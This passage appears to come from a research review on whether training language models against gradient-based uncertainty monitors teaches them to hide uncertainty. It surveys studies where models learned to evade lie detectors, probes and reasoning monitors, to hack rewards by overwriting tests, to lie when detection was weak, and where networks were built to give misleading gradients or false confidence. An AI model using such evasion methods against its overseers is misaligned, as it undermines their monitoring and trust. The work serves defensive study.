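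Finlay and Oberman estimated the gradient's size by comparing the loss at the image with the loss a short distance away in the gradient's direction. This avoids a slow double backward pass and makes the penalty less local. If the loss is almost flat at the image but rises by 0.05 over a distance of 0.01, a penalty on the exact squared gradient would be close to zero, while the estimate gives (0.05 / 0.01)² = 25. Flattening the loss at a single point therefore does little to reduce the estimated penalty.

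On CIFAR-10, attacks of up to 8 levels fooled an undefended network on 98.94% of images and a network with the penalty on 58.69%. A network trained with PGD was fooled less often (46.02%) but made more errors on unaltered images (16.33% compared with 9.02%). Finlay and Oberman tested for masking by adding an attack that uses no gradients and another that searches far from the original image. PGD still found the closest adversarial image in most cases, as expected if the gradients are informative. Another attack did better on a significant share of images, so the gradients were not a perfect guide.

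These tests covered 1,000 images from each dataset and predate AutoAttack. The straight-line error is also an estimate, and the resulting bound was wrong on some images. Protection was weaker on ImageNet, where attacks of 8 levels still succeeded on 95.93% of images. This weakness is different from masking because the attacks easily exposed it.

In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) penalised the exact input gradient and then used the resulting networks to make adversarial images. These images fooled the other networks tested about as well as they fooled the penalised networks. Single-step training in the Inception experiments had made a network's attacks weaker against other networks, whereas this penalty seems to have made them more effective. The penalised networks also gave higher probabilities to the classes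 they did not choose, so the penalty had not simply driven them towards extreme confidence.

### A penalty that resembles GradNorm

Ross and Doshi-Velez also tested a variant they call certainty sensitivity. It penalises the input gradient of the divergence between the network's output and a uniform distribution. GradNorm uses the same divergence but takes its gradient with respect to the last layer's weights.

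Pressure from GradNorm would push a model to enlarge its gradients, while the certainty-sensitivity penalty pushes it to shrink them. In the toy classifier of dogs and horses, doubling the dog weight makes the classifier overconfident. When x is 2, this raises the input gradient of the divergence from 0.38 to 0.96, so the penalty discourages the change. The same doubling reduces the size of the input gradient of the ordinary loss, with the label "dog", from 0.12 to 0.04. A penalty on that gradient would therefore encourage overconfidence here, although such a penalty did not lead to extreme confidence in the larger networks.

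On photographs of house numbers, the certainty-sensitivity penalty protected slightly less against FGSM than the ordinary penalty and sometimes destabilised training. Penalising the input gradient of the network's own entropy seemed to have no effect. These comparisons measured accuracy under attack, not how reliable the networks' uncertainty was.

Some evidence suggests that penalising certainty sensitivity left the gradients meaningful. Ross and Doshi-Velez used gradient-based attacks to turn handwritten digits into images that the networks classified as other digits, then showed them to 11 people. The participants agreed with the network's new classification for 16.4% of the images made with a penalised network, compared with 2.0% for an undefended one. Following a spoiled gradient would be unlikely to produce a recognisable digit. But this was a small pilot study, and it provides little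 evidence about parameter gradients.

### What separates the two outcomes

Whether training spoils a gradient signal depends a great deal on how far the signal extrapolates. FGSM uses the gradient at one point to predict the loss far away, and its training includes no check on the points in between. Shorter steps, comparisons with a second point and Finlay and Oberman's estimate all reduce the unchecked distance. GradNorm and the squared gradient norm are purely local, since they describe the effect of extremely small changes to the weights. EPGS compares two gradients, so it should be somewhat harder to satisfy with a change at a single point.

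Collapse also depends on how hard the intended solution is. Networks learned real robustness when it was easy enough to learn. On CIFAR-10, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that all the training methods they compared worked about equally well for changes of up to 6 levels. With random starts, FGSM training worked up to 9 levels, but accuracy under PGD was 0% at 10. On ImageNet, plain FGSM training did not collapse at 2 or 4 levels.

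Every image in these experiments came with a correct label, so the network could always improve by learning the task. If a language model has never seen the answer to a question, training it against a confidence monitor penalizes it for looking unsure but can't teach it the answer. Raising its confidence may be much easier than learning the answer, and the task loss can't discourage that on questions without labels.

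Pan proposes that the effect also depends on **where the training procedure measures the signal**. A penalty measured from the unaltered image depends on a point that the network can't move. Pan argues that measuring from the attack's starting point rewards the network for flattening the gradient that the attack uses, which creates a masking loop. The evidence for this loop is weak because the only result listed for that arrangement is a single run with 49.85% accuracy under AutoAttack, which shows no collapse.

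The last difference is **whose gradients produce the signal**. Tramèr and colleagues based their remedy on it, mixing in attacks made with other, fixed networks, whose gradients training could not alter. On Inception v3, the loss from the single-step attack then rose from 7% of the multi-step loss to between 13% and 18%, depending on which fixed networks they used. But when Vivek and Babu trained CIFAR-10 networks this way, accuracy under PGD never exceeded 7.11%. A monitor could also take its gradients from a frozen copy of the model. Training could not distort those gradients, but the score would describe the frozen copy's uncertainty, which may differ from that of the model in use.

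## Have networks been made to show misleading gradients or false confidence?

The gradients became misleading by accident in the single-step training experiments. Other researchers have tried to produce misleading gradients or false confidence on purpose, and their results show how far someone can manipulate these signals.

Even so, no published experiment appears to have trained a model against a gradient-based uncertainty score and then checked whether the model had become less uncertain. In the closest experiment, the researchers added a gradient score to the training loss to make the score more informative.

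### A gradient score inside the training loss

*Backpropagated Gradient Representations for Anomaly Detection* (Kwon, Prabhushankar and colleagues, 2020) used autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short list of numbers and then reconstruct the image from that list. The half that does the reconstruction is called the decoder. Each autoencoder was trained on a single class of image, such as ships, and then had to tell new images of ships from images of other things.

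The usual warning sign is a large reconstruction error. Kwon and colleagues added a second one, which they called the gradient loss:

gradient loss = −(average over the decoder's layers of the cosine similarity of g and ḡ),

where g is the parameter gradient of the reconstruction error at the current training step and ḡ is the average of the gradients from all earlier steps. The gradient loss is lowest when g points the same way as the earlier gradients. It was part of the training loss, as a differentiated penalty. After training, the same quantity served as a monitor, since the gradient for an unfamiliar image should point in a different direction.

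The autoencoder could have satisfied this penalty by making the gradients for all images, familiar or not, point the same way, which would have given an AUROC of about 0.5. The gradient loss instead averaged an AUROC of 0.661 across the ten classes of CIFAR-10, compared with 0.564 for the reconstruction error of an ordinary autoencoder. The gradient loss did better in seven of the ten classes, with the biggest gains for cars and trucks, where the reconstruction error was worse than guessing. On images of traffic signs, its average advantage ranged from 0.089 in snow to 0.612 in rain.

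Training on a gradient score therefore does not necessarily make the score useless. But Kwon and colleagues kept the gradient loss's weight low, at 0.03, so that the autoencoder would learn to reconstruct images first. They also report no AUROC for the gradient loss in an autoencoder trained without it, so the penalty may have improved or worsened the score.

The penalty applied only to familiar images, which the autoencoder was learning to reconstruct anyway, and never to inputs it had no way to learn. This is the biggest difference from the case of concern.

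### Moving a score built from parameter gradients

Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, did optimise weights in order to make a gradient-based score misleading. Their target was the influence function, which estimates how much each training example affected a model's predictions. For a training example and a test example, it is

influence = −(g_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ g_train,

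where g_test and g_train are the parameter gradients of the loss on the two examples and H is the table of second derivatives of the average training loss. Some proposals would pay data suppliers according to these scores, which gives a supplier and a dishonest model trainer a reason to inflate them.

Yadav and colleagues used linear classifiers on features from a fixed image network. Starting from an honestly trained classifier, they searched for nearby weights that would make one chosen training example the most influential. They repeated this for 50 randomly chosen examples in each of three image datasets.

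| Image collection | Success with accuracy within 3 points of the honest model | Best success at any accuracy | Accuracy lost in the best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64% | 90% | 5.7 points |
| Caltech-101 | 74% | 85% | 3.8 points |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 88% | 94% | 5.4 points |

Giving the chosen example extra weight in ordinary training never moved it to first place. On CIFAR-10, maximising only the example's own influence brought it into the top ten 44% of the time when accuracy had to stay within 3 points. The full method, which also lowered the influence of every example ranked above it and tried several starting points, succeeded 64% of the time. How easily training can move a gradient-based score can therefore depend heavily on the objective.

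Yadav and colleagues proved that, for some combinations of training and test data, no logistic regression model (a type of linear classifier) can give a particular example a score that puts it near the top of the ranking.

These classifiers could not hide anything in the strict sense. A linear classifier's gradients and H depend only on the features, the probabilities and the labels, apart from a fixed term in H if training penalises large weights. If the features and probabilities stay the same, so do the influence scores. The manipulation must therefore have changed the classifiers' probabilities. Accuracy barely changed because it measures only whether the top answer is right.

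A second attack in the same paper multiplied all the weights of a logistic regression model by a positive constant. This leaves every predicted label the same but makes the probabilities more or less extreme, as in the toy classifier whose weight rose from 1 to 5. A procedure then used the altered influence scores to reweight training data so that a later model would be fairer. The attack made the gap between groups in how often that model gave a favourable prediction up to 16% larger.

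In a deep network, unlike a linear classifier, the gradients can change while the outputs stay the same. An attack on a deep network might therefore leave less evidence in the outputs, but Yadav and colleagues left large models to future work.

### A second network that dominates the gradient

Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, came closer to strict hiding. They fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, for tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive, then deliberately changed it so that its input gradients became misleading while nearly all its predictions stayed the same. The gradients were meant to explain the model's answers by crediting each word according to the gradient of the loss with respect to that word's embedding.

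Wang and colleagues trained a small second network, which they called a facade, to give all the possible answers nearly equal probability and to have a gradient that fell mostly on the first word of the text. They then added its outputs to BERT's. The combined model almost always gave BERT's answer because the facade favoured no answer, but the facade's gradient was large enough to dominate BERT's.

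A small output can have a large gradient if it changes quickly. Suppose BERT contributes 3x to an output and the facade contributes 0.01 × sin(1000x). The facade never changes the output by more than 0.01, but its slope at x = 0 is 10, compared with 3 for BERT, so it accounts for most of the gradient there.

The combined model's predictions matched the original's 99% of the time on sentiment and 98% on inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The table shows how often three explanation methods ranked the first word as the most important.

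| Explanation method | Sentiment, original | Sentiment, combined | Inference, original | Inference, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 8.3% | 99.5% | 0.6% | 98.3% |
| Gradient averaged over noisy copies of the input | 7.9% | 98.3% | 1.1% | 97.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 2.2% | 2.8% | 0.3% | 2.5% |

The manipulation was less effective on a question-answering task, where the plain gradient ranked the first word highest 49.0% of the time, up from 0.5%.

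Averaging gradients had defeated the adversarial defences that relied on randomness, because random errors cancel out. It did not help here because the facade's gradient is biased toward the first word in every noisy copy of the input.

Integrated gradients were mostly unaffected by the facade because they measure change over a distance. The method starts from a blank input, moves in small steps to the real one and adds up the gradients along the way. The total credit for all the words equals the difference between the outputs at the two ends. In the sine example, going from x = 0 to x = 1 gives BERT's part a credit of 3 and the facade's part only 0.01 × sin(1000), or about 0.008. The facade's steep upward and downward slopes nearly cancel out because its output ends almost where it began. The first word therefore gains very little, even though it gets nearly all of the facade's credit.

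Wang and colleagues explain the result by the fact that integrated gradients give the same attributions for two models whose predictions are equal on all inputs, a condition the original and combined models nearly meet. Plain input gradients are also identical for identical functions. The two methods differ here because the models are only nearly the same, and a tiny change in a function can greatly alter its slope at one point but not the difference between its values at two distant points.

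Integrated gradients did not always resist the manipulation. In another version of the experiment, Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned BERT to make its own gradients smaller. Integrated gradients then ranked the first word highest in 47.8% of sentiment cases but only 5.6% of inference cases.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether a misleading gradient could hide a classifier's reliance on gender. They trained the classifier to tell surgeons from physicians by their biographies, using data in which few surgeons were women and few physicians were men. In the original model, the plain gradient assigned gender pronouns 15% more importance than the average word. After they added a facade that shifted importance to common words such as "the", it assigned the pronouns 56% less. They reused the facade from the sentiment task without retraining it. Integrated gradients still assigned the pronouns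 more importance than average.

### From explanations to confidence scores

A facade would probably affect confidence monitors much as the unused feature did in the three-class example. It would add to the squared gradient norm, making the combined model look less confident than BERT alone. But it would also raise the GradNorm score, making the model look more confident on that monitor. Wang and colleagues measured only input gradients, so neither effect has experimental support.

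It is also unclear whether ordinary training would find such a solution. Wang and colleagues trained the facade separately and then attached it. In preliminary experiments, they tried training all of a single language model to change its gradients, as a monitor's penalty would, and its accuracy fell noticeably.

Whole-model training has been more successful with images. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) deliberately trained vision models to give misleading gradient-based explanations, and Yadav and colleagues list this among the attacks that kept test accuracy close to the original model's. Dombrowski and colleagues (2019) also manipulated explanations, but they changed the inputs rather than the model's weights. Wang and colleagues point out that changing the input is often unrealistic when an auditor wants to know about a model's decision on a particular input.

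### Training a model to look unsure

Researchers have also trained a model to express uncertainty it did not have. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) considers a lender that wants to turn away certain applicants without openly rejecting them. The lender's model could report low confidence for those applicants, which would send them into a long manual review. Unlike the other attacks on weights, this one targets the softmax probability and involves no gradient-based score.

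Their method, Mirage, trains the model normally except on a chosen group of inputs. For those inputs, it pushes the output towards a nearly uniform distribution that still slightly favours the correct class. With C classes, the target probabilities are

correct class: ε + (1 − ε)/C; every other class: (1 − ε)/C.

With three classes and ε = 0.1, the targets are 0.4 for the correct class and 0.3 for each of the others. The model still gives the right answer, so the problem can show up in a check of its calibration but not of its accuracy.

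Rabanser and colleagues also proved that someone can build such a model by hand. The builder adds neurons that detect when an input's features fall within chosen ranges. These neurons add fixed amounts to the logits for those inputs and leave the outputs for all other inputs unchanged.

The same construction can create false confidence. For example, adding 5 to one of two equal logits raises that class's probability from 0.5 to 0.993 and shrinks its gradients because the softmax saturates.

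This proves that a network can be falsely confident about one group of inputs and unchanged on the rest. It is weaker evidence that a monitor's penalty would produce such a network. A developer using Mirage chooses the inputs, supplies their correct labels and specifies the output for each one. A penalty for looking unsure does none of this, but it would apply most strongly to the inputs with the worst scores.

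### Changing the input instead of the model

An attacker can make a network's confidence misleading by changing its inputs slightly, without changing the network. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) describes an attack that makes image classifiers less confident in their right answers and more confident in their wrong ones. The attack computes the gradient of the classifier's confidence in its answer with respect to the input image. It then changes the image slightly to lower the confidence if the answer is right, or to raise it if the answer is wrong. If the answer changes, the attack halves the step and tries again.

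They measured the damage by the average error rate among the answers a user would keep, taken over every possible confidence threshold. For ResNet50, a standard ImageNet classifier, it rose as follows:

| Largest permitted change to each colour value | Average error rate among kept answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0% | 76.01% |
| 0.0005 | 14.2% | 76.01% |
| 0.005 | 43.7% | 76.01% |
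| 0.05 | 45.7% | 76.01% |

If confidence were unrelated to correctness, the error rate among kept answers would be about 24%, the same as for all answers. The two larger attacks raised it well above that, so the classifier was generally more confident when it was wrong. The attack used gradients from ten other networks with the same architecture rather than ResNet50's own. When the attack had full access to a different classifier, EfficientNet, nearly all of that classifier's most confident 20% of answers were wrong after changes of at most 0.005.

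The attack requires the correct labels to identify which answers are wrong. In 2023, Ledda, Angioni and colleagues removed this requirement in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* by trying to lower the uncertainty of every prediction, right or wrong. They tested three methods of estimating uncertainty. Two of them, dropout and deep ensembles, compare several predictions for the same image. Dropout runs one network many times with random neurons switched off, while a deep ensemble uses several separately trained networks. The third method measures how far an image's features are from the centre of the nearest class.

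Ledda and colleagues tested unfamiliar inputs by mixing 600 images from CIFAR-10 with 900 from CIFAR-100 and attacking the unfamiliar ones. Without an attack, dropout and ensembles were good at rejecting unfamiliar images. As the attack was allowed to change the images more, these methods got worse, until they rejected familiar images before unfamiliar ones.

Ledda and colleagues found ensembles the least robust of the methods they tested, while Galil and El-Yaniv found them more robust than a single network. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the teams made different comparisons. Ledda and colleagues looked mainly at how far an attack could reduce the variation between predictions, while Galil and El-Yaniv looked at whether confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones.

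Two studies found that raising a model's confidence in its current answer can fool an uncertainty score better than attacking the score itself. Galil and El-Yaniv tested SelectiveNet, a classifier with a separate output that decides whether to answer. With one version of the network, the error rate among accepted answers rose from 0.67% to 7.72% when they attacked that output and to 8.29% when they attacked the softmax confidence. Ledda and colleagues found that pushing all the predictions towards the most likely class reduced the variation between dropout predictions more than minimising the variation directly.

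As with the LID detector, becoming overconfident may therefore be enough to satisfy a monitor, without any solution specific to it.

Neither team tested a gradient-based monitor. The nearest test of such a monitor concerns harmful prompts, not uncertainty. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) optimised prompts to get past GradSafe, which caught only 12% of them on one language model and none on another.

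Attacks on inputs may also be relevant to a model in training. The model can't choose the questions it receives, but it writes the answers, and a monitor such as the squared gradient norm or EPGS computes its score from both. If some answers get a good score for reasons unrelated to knowledge, reward-only pressure could teach the model to write them. The model would then be changing part of the monitor's input, much as these attackers did, without any derivative passing through the monitor.

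### Defences that start from lower confidence

Adversarial training offers some protection against attacks on uncertainty. In *On the robustness of adversarial training against uncertainty attacks* (2025), Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues measured this protection in 23 adversarially trained image classifiers. For each image, they searched for the small changes that would make the classifier's output most confident and least confident. The difference in entropy between the two outputs is the uncertainty span, and a small span means an attacker has little control over the classifier's confidence.

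Part of the protection comes from underconfidence. If the true probability of a class is z and an attacker can shift the model's probability by β, they showed that the best output for a two-class model under adversarial training is

z − β × (2z − 1).

When z is 0.9 and β is 0.1, this gives 0.82. The model's confidence is then lower than the evidence supports, so an attack has to raise it further to make the model overconfident. Before any attack, nearly all the classifiers were underconfident. After an attack that raised their confidence, 5 of the 15 CIFAR-10 classifiers and 4 of the 8 ImageNet classifiers were overconfident. The most overconfident was the ImageNet network that Wong and colleagues had trained with single-step attacks. It had been almost perfectly calibrated before its confidence was raised.

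The difference looked larger in segmentation, where a network labels every pixel of an image. An attacker could move the average entropy by 2.64, out of a maximum of about 3.04, in an undefended network, but by only 0.25 in an adversarially trained one. But the two networks had different architectures, so the training may not explain the whole gap.

Even the defended classifiers sometimes failed badly. One classifier's entropy separated CIFAR-10 images from unfamiliar CIFAR-100 images with an AUROC of 0.840. When the attack changed the unfamiliar images by up to 8 brightness levels, the AUROC fell to 0.348, much worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

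The smallest uncertainty span was 0.149, less than half the next smallest. But Ledda and colleagues marked this result as unreliable because classifiers with that architecture are known to have obfuscated gradients. Their attack followed the gradients, so it may have missed changes that would have altered the classifier's confidence much more.

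## What happens when language models are trained with a monitor's score in the reward?

The people who attacked explanations and confidence scores were trying to produce a specific false signal. A developer who penalises a model for looking unsure may produce one unintentionally. Several teams have trained language models with a monitor's score in the reward, but their monitors used the model's text or its activations (the intermediate values inside the network), not gradients.

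### Penalising flagged reasoning

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) had a monitor read the reasoning that a language model wrote before answering. During reinforcement learning, they penalised the model when this reasoning revealed a plan for reward hacking. According to a summary in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025), the reasoning changed so that it no longer set off the monitor. The penalty can therefore make the reasoning less informative without stopping the hacking.

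Reasoning can also become uninformative without any monitor in the reward. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three models on rewards that contradicted their instructions. In one task, the prompt set a word limit and the reward favoured answers that exceeded it. A monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of the answers that exploited such rewards. So if a monitor stops working during training, the penalty based on its score may not be the cause. A developer would need a comparison run without the penalty to find out.

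### When a lie detector produced honest models

Cundy and Gleave built about 65,000 examples, each with some facts, a question about them, a truthful reply and a reply that contradicted the facts. They used 5% of the examples to train a simple detector, which classified replies as truthful or false from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. They then used the detector to help label the rest, simulating a reviewer who prefers a lie unless the detector flags it. A truthful reply scored 1, an undetected lie 2 and a detected lie −1.

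They trained models on these labels with two algorithms, GRPO and DPO. GRPO is a form of reward-only training on answers that the model writes itself. A separate model, trained to predict the labels, supplied the rewards. DPO trains only on the existing pairs of replies, so the model writes no answers of its own during training.

| Algorithm | Lies the detector caught during labelling | Trained model's answers that were lies |
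|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | about 80% | 15% |

With GRPO, the rate of lying jumped to over 85% once the detector caught fewer than about 75% of lies. With DPO, it rose gradually and stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates.

The rewards alone don't explain the jump. If the detector catches a share t of lies at random, the average reward for a lie is 2 × (1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t, which is less than the reward of 1 for the truth whenever t is above one third. At a detection rate of 57%, the average reward for a lie would be only 0.29, yet the model lied 93% of the time. It had probably learned which lies the detector tends to miss. In line with this, Cundy and Gleave found that a more powerful reward model generally led to more lying at the same detection rate.

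Staying close to the original model also helped. GRPO encourages this by subtracting a penalty, β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained model's output probabilities and a reference model's. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, lying fell towards zero as β increased. With β below 0.05, though, about 90% of answers were undetected lies. When the detector caught about 90% of lies, β mattered much less. The reference model came from a chat model that its developers had already trained to be honest, which is presumably why staying close to it reduced lying.

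Cundy and Gleave recommend detectors that catch more than 90% of lies, algorithms with little exploration, a high β, and a separate monitor kept out of training. Keeping a monitor out of training does not fully protect it, because McGuinness and colleagues (2025) found that evasion learned on some monitors carried over to others that were not used in training.

### Errors that a model can learn

In a study of reward hacking, a monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it worked during training. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a four-billion-parameter model on programming problems with a loophole that let it overwrite the tests. They penalised answers flagged by one of two monitors: a larger language model that read the code, or a probe, a small classifier that reads activations.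 Most runs still ended in reward hacking.

Artificial monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy, made by randomly flipping some of the true labels, did as well as the real monitors or better, even where the real ones had been more accurate before training. Random errors have no pattern for a model to learn. With the 90% monitor, a hack received an average reward of 0.8 and an honest attempt about 1.25, so training favored honest attempts.

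Interventions that passed more of the monitor's signal into training suppressed reward hacking better, but models also evaded them more often. Adding easier problems reduced hacking both with and without a monitor. When Wong, Engels and Nanda applied these findings to medical advice and biographies, some of the redesigned interventions reduced reward hacking to its level before training.

Their most relevant result for gradient-based monitors comes from running the trained model's answers through both the trained and original models and comparing the probe's scores on their activations. The trained model's activations scored 0.24 lower on a scale from 0 to 1, even though no gradient had passed through the probe. Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) had earlier suggested that an ordinary reward penalty would not be enough to cause this.

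A probe trained on data from the same programming task suppressed the hacking, but its scores still fell by 0.32 in new training runs. They did not fall in repeats of the runs that had supplied the probe's data. Good behaviour therefore doesn't guarantee that the monitor still works. Gupta and Jenner (2025) found that models trained against activation monitors learned to evade some of them but not others.

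Internal signals may last longer if the reward doesn't depend on them. In *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026), a model learned to bluff because bluffing earned more reward. A probe fitted before training could still read the truth from the model's activations in the one setting where the paper reports this test.

### Selecting answers, and reading a frozen model

The mildest form of pressure is to choose among a model's answers without training it. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, did this to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They used about 400 labelled examples to train a probe on a reward model's activations, and the probe reached 94% accuracy on held-out data. They then subtracted a multiple of the probe's score from the reward. With the multiple they used, the penalty varied about three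 quarters as much as the reward.

Researchers had a language model write up to 32 comments on each of 300 poems and kept the comment with the highest reward. They measured sycophancy as how much more positive the comments became when the user claimed to like the poem. As the number of comments to choose from grew, sycophancy increased under the original reward and decreased under the penalised reward.

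This success is weak evidence about training. Picking the best of 32 answers can make any particular answer at most 32 times as likely, so an answer that the model would write once in 100,000 attempts still appears less than once in 3,000. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update starts from the model that the previous updates produced.

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, did train the model, and their setup is the closest of these to a confidence monitor. Probes flagged doubtful claims in long answers by Gemma-3-12B-IT, and the model then chose whether to keep, retract or correct each one. Other probes estimated whether it had handled the claim well, and these estimates formed part of the reward. The reward probes used activations from a frozen copy of the original model, so training could not change how that copy represented a given text.

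After 360 training steps, the model by itself made 10% fewer false claims. It averaged 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so the drop did not come from saying less. The paper's headline figure of a 58% reduction includes corrections made while the model is writing and a choice among 32 versions of each correction. Prasad and colleagues also tried the reward probes on the trained model's own activations. The rates of successful corrections and retractions barely changed, so the probes still seem to work after training, though this check covered a single run.

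The frozen copy may have helped, but freezing isn't enough. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment on self-certainty, the reward failed precisely when a frozen copy computed it. Prasad and colleagues also rewarded the model for a good retraction, so admitting an error could score as high as appearing to be right.

### Why a penalty on gradients needs second derivatives

Developers can use a gradient-based score as a reward in the same way, by computing it for each answer. Putting the score directly into the loss is harder, because the optimiser must then differentiate a gradient. For the squared gradient norm,

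derivative of ‖g‖² = 2 × H × g,

where g is the gradient of the answer's probability and H is the table of that probability's second derivatives.

The two-weight network f = w₂ × w₁ × x shows the calculation, with f in place of the probability. When w₁ = 3, w₂ = 1 and x = 1, the gradient g is (1, 3). H has zeros on its diagonal and ones elsewhere, because the slope for each weight equals the other weight. H × g is therefore (3, 1), and the derivative of the score is twice that, (6, 2). Differentiating the score, w₁² + w₂², directly gives the same result.

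A model with eight billion weights would have 64 billion billion entries in H, but the optimiser needs only the product H × g. Software can compute this by running a second backward pass through the first one. It can also estimate the product by moving the weights slightly along g and computing the gradient again. In the example, a step of 0.01 changes the weights to 3.01 and 1.03, where the gradient is (1.03, 3.01). Dividing the change in the gradient by 0.01 gives (3, 1), as before.

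Both methods need substantial computing resources for a large language model. A second backward pass takes a lot of memory because it needs the intermediate values from both the forward pass and the first backward pass. The estimate avoids this but requires another full gradient. The monitor also needs a separate gradient for every answer, whereas ordinary training only needs their sum. At two bytes per number, one gradient of an eight-billion-parameter model fills 16 gigabytes. Wong, Engels and Nanda used 256 answers at each training step, so differentiating the penalty in a similar run would take 256 separate gradients and 256 products with H at each step.

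Some monitors would take less compute to differentiate. GradNorm can be computed from only features and output probabilities, so an ordinary backward pass can differentiate it. EPGS takes its gradients from the last transformer block, so second derivatives are needed only for that block and the output layer. But for monitors that use the whole network, developers are more likely to use the score as a reward or for selection.

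Putting the monitor's score in the reward gives the optimiser far less information about the monitor than differentiating a penalty with respect to the model's weights. A run of 400 steps with 256 answers per step gives 102,400 rewards. Differentiating the penalty on one answer from a four-billion-parameter model gives four billion numbers, one for each weight. Many of those numbers may be of little use, but they include the directions needed for strict hiding.

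A model should learn concealment more slowly from a reward because it gets fewer clues. Zhao and colleagues' results fit this, since self-certainty soon failed as part of the loss but gave stable training as a reward. The shift in the probe's scores shows that a reward can still affect a monitor's readings of the model's internals. But the model's answers also changed, so the shift was not strict hiding.

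### What carries over to gradient-based monitors

Gradient-based monitors would start out less accurate than Cundy and Gleave's lie detector, which caught about 91% of lies while wrongly flagging 1% of truthful replies. EPGS had an AUROC of at most 0.78 on questions that a model answered consistently. If the scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, it would catch at most about 11% of wrong answers while wrongly flagging 1% of right ones. The highest AUROC that Liew and colleagues reported for EPGS in any test was 0.97, which corresponds to catching about 63%. Both rates are too low to meet the threshold in Cundy and Gleave's tests, where GRPO began to produce mostly dishonest models when the detection rate fell to about 75%, although that threshold probably depends on the task and the payoffs.

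These monitors also make consistent errors, which the artificial monitors did not. Saturation lowers the squared gradient norm for right and wrong answers alike.

A Kullback–Leibler penalty, which keeps the model close to a reference, would protect against only some of the possible outcomes. It depends on output probabilities, so it discourages a model from becoming much more confident than the reference. But if training rescales the weights without changing any output, the divergence stays at zero however much the gradients change. The penalty that helped keep Cundy and Gleave's models honest would therefore do nothing to prevent strict hiding.

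Their models could also easily be honest, because the prompt contained the true answer. A model that doesn't know the answer can be honest only by declining or expressing doubt. If the monitor also penalises those responses, the model has no honest way to earn the reward.

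## How can hidden uncertainty be told apart from real confidence?

When a model's score improves during training against a monitor, the developer needs another measurement to find out why. The most informative one uses questions with checkable answers. The others don't need such answers, but each misses at least one way of hiding uncertainty. The evidence on how well these measurements work comes from ordinary models and adversarial defences, not from models trained against such a monitor.

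### Questions with known answers

Suppose that before training, a monitor accepts 600 of 1,000 fresh questions and flags the other 400. The model answers 540 of the accepted questions and 100 of the flagged ones correctly, for an overall accuracy of 64%. After training, the monitor accepts 900 of the questions, and the model answers 630 of those and 10 of the 100 flagged ones correctly. Its accuracy is still 64%, but the error rate among accepted answers has risen from 10% to 30%, so the improvement in the monitor's score did not come from learning.

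The model's average expressed confidence shows which kind of hiding occurred. If it is still 0.64, only the monitor's score has changed, which is strict hiding. If it has risen to 0.85, the model has become overconfident. An ordinary calibration check would detect the overconfidence but not the strict hiding, so the developer also has to compare the monitor's score with accuracy.

Evaluators can test a model's confidence on questions nobody has answered yet, provided they can check its answers afterwards. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) gave 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis to ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, dropped 13 after an audit and asked the model to resolve the other 87. On average it put its chance of success at 61.7%, but it resolved only 10.3%. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated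 probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 50% every time.

Fresh questions also have to stay out of training data. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) keeps its 200 questions private for this reason, although that makes them harder for outsiders to audit. Among the 15 language models it tested, the most accurate was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. Higher accuracy therefore doesn't establish that a model's confidence has become more reliable.

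Testing a random sample of inputs can easily miss rare cases of hidden uncertainty. If a model hides its uncertainty on one input in 1,000, a sample of 500 has a 61% chance of containing no such input.

### Agreement between answers

Without labels, a developer can ask the model the same question several times and measure how often its answers agree. In the three-class example, with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, two sampled answers agree about 35% of the time. An unused feature can raise the GradNorm score without changing those probabilities, so the answers would still disagree just as often, revealing the hidden uncertainty.

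This check fails when a model is overconfident. As the two-class classifier's probability rises from 0.731 to 0.993, the chance that two randomly sampled answers agree goes from 61% to 99%.

Comparing separately trained models can expose some of this overconfidence. Suppose the training data leave two answers to a question equally plausible, and each model settles on one by chance and becomes almost certain of it. Each model will then give the same answer almost every time it is asked, but two such models will disagree on about half of these questions. Comparing them would not expose a falsehood that both had learned from the same data, because they would agree on it.

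Both versions take more compute than a gradient. In tests by Grünefeld and colleagues, their gradient score was 46 to 107 times as fast as methods that sample extra answers. A developer might therefore run the gradient monitor on every answer and audit a few of them with sampling.

### Changing the weights at random

The squared gradient norm is meant to predict how much an output would vary if the weights varied. A developer can test the prediction by adding random noise to the weights many times and measuring the spread of the outputs.

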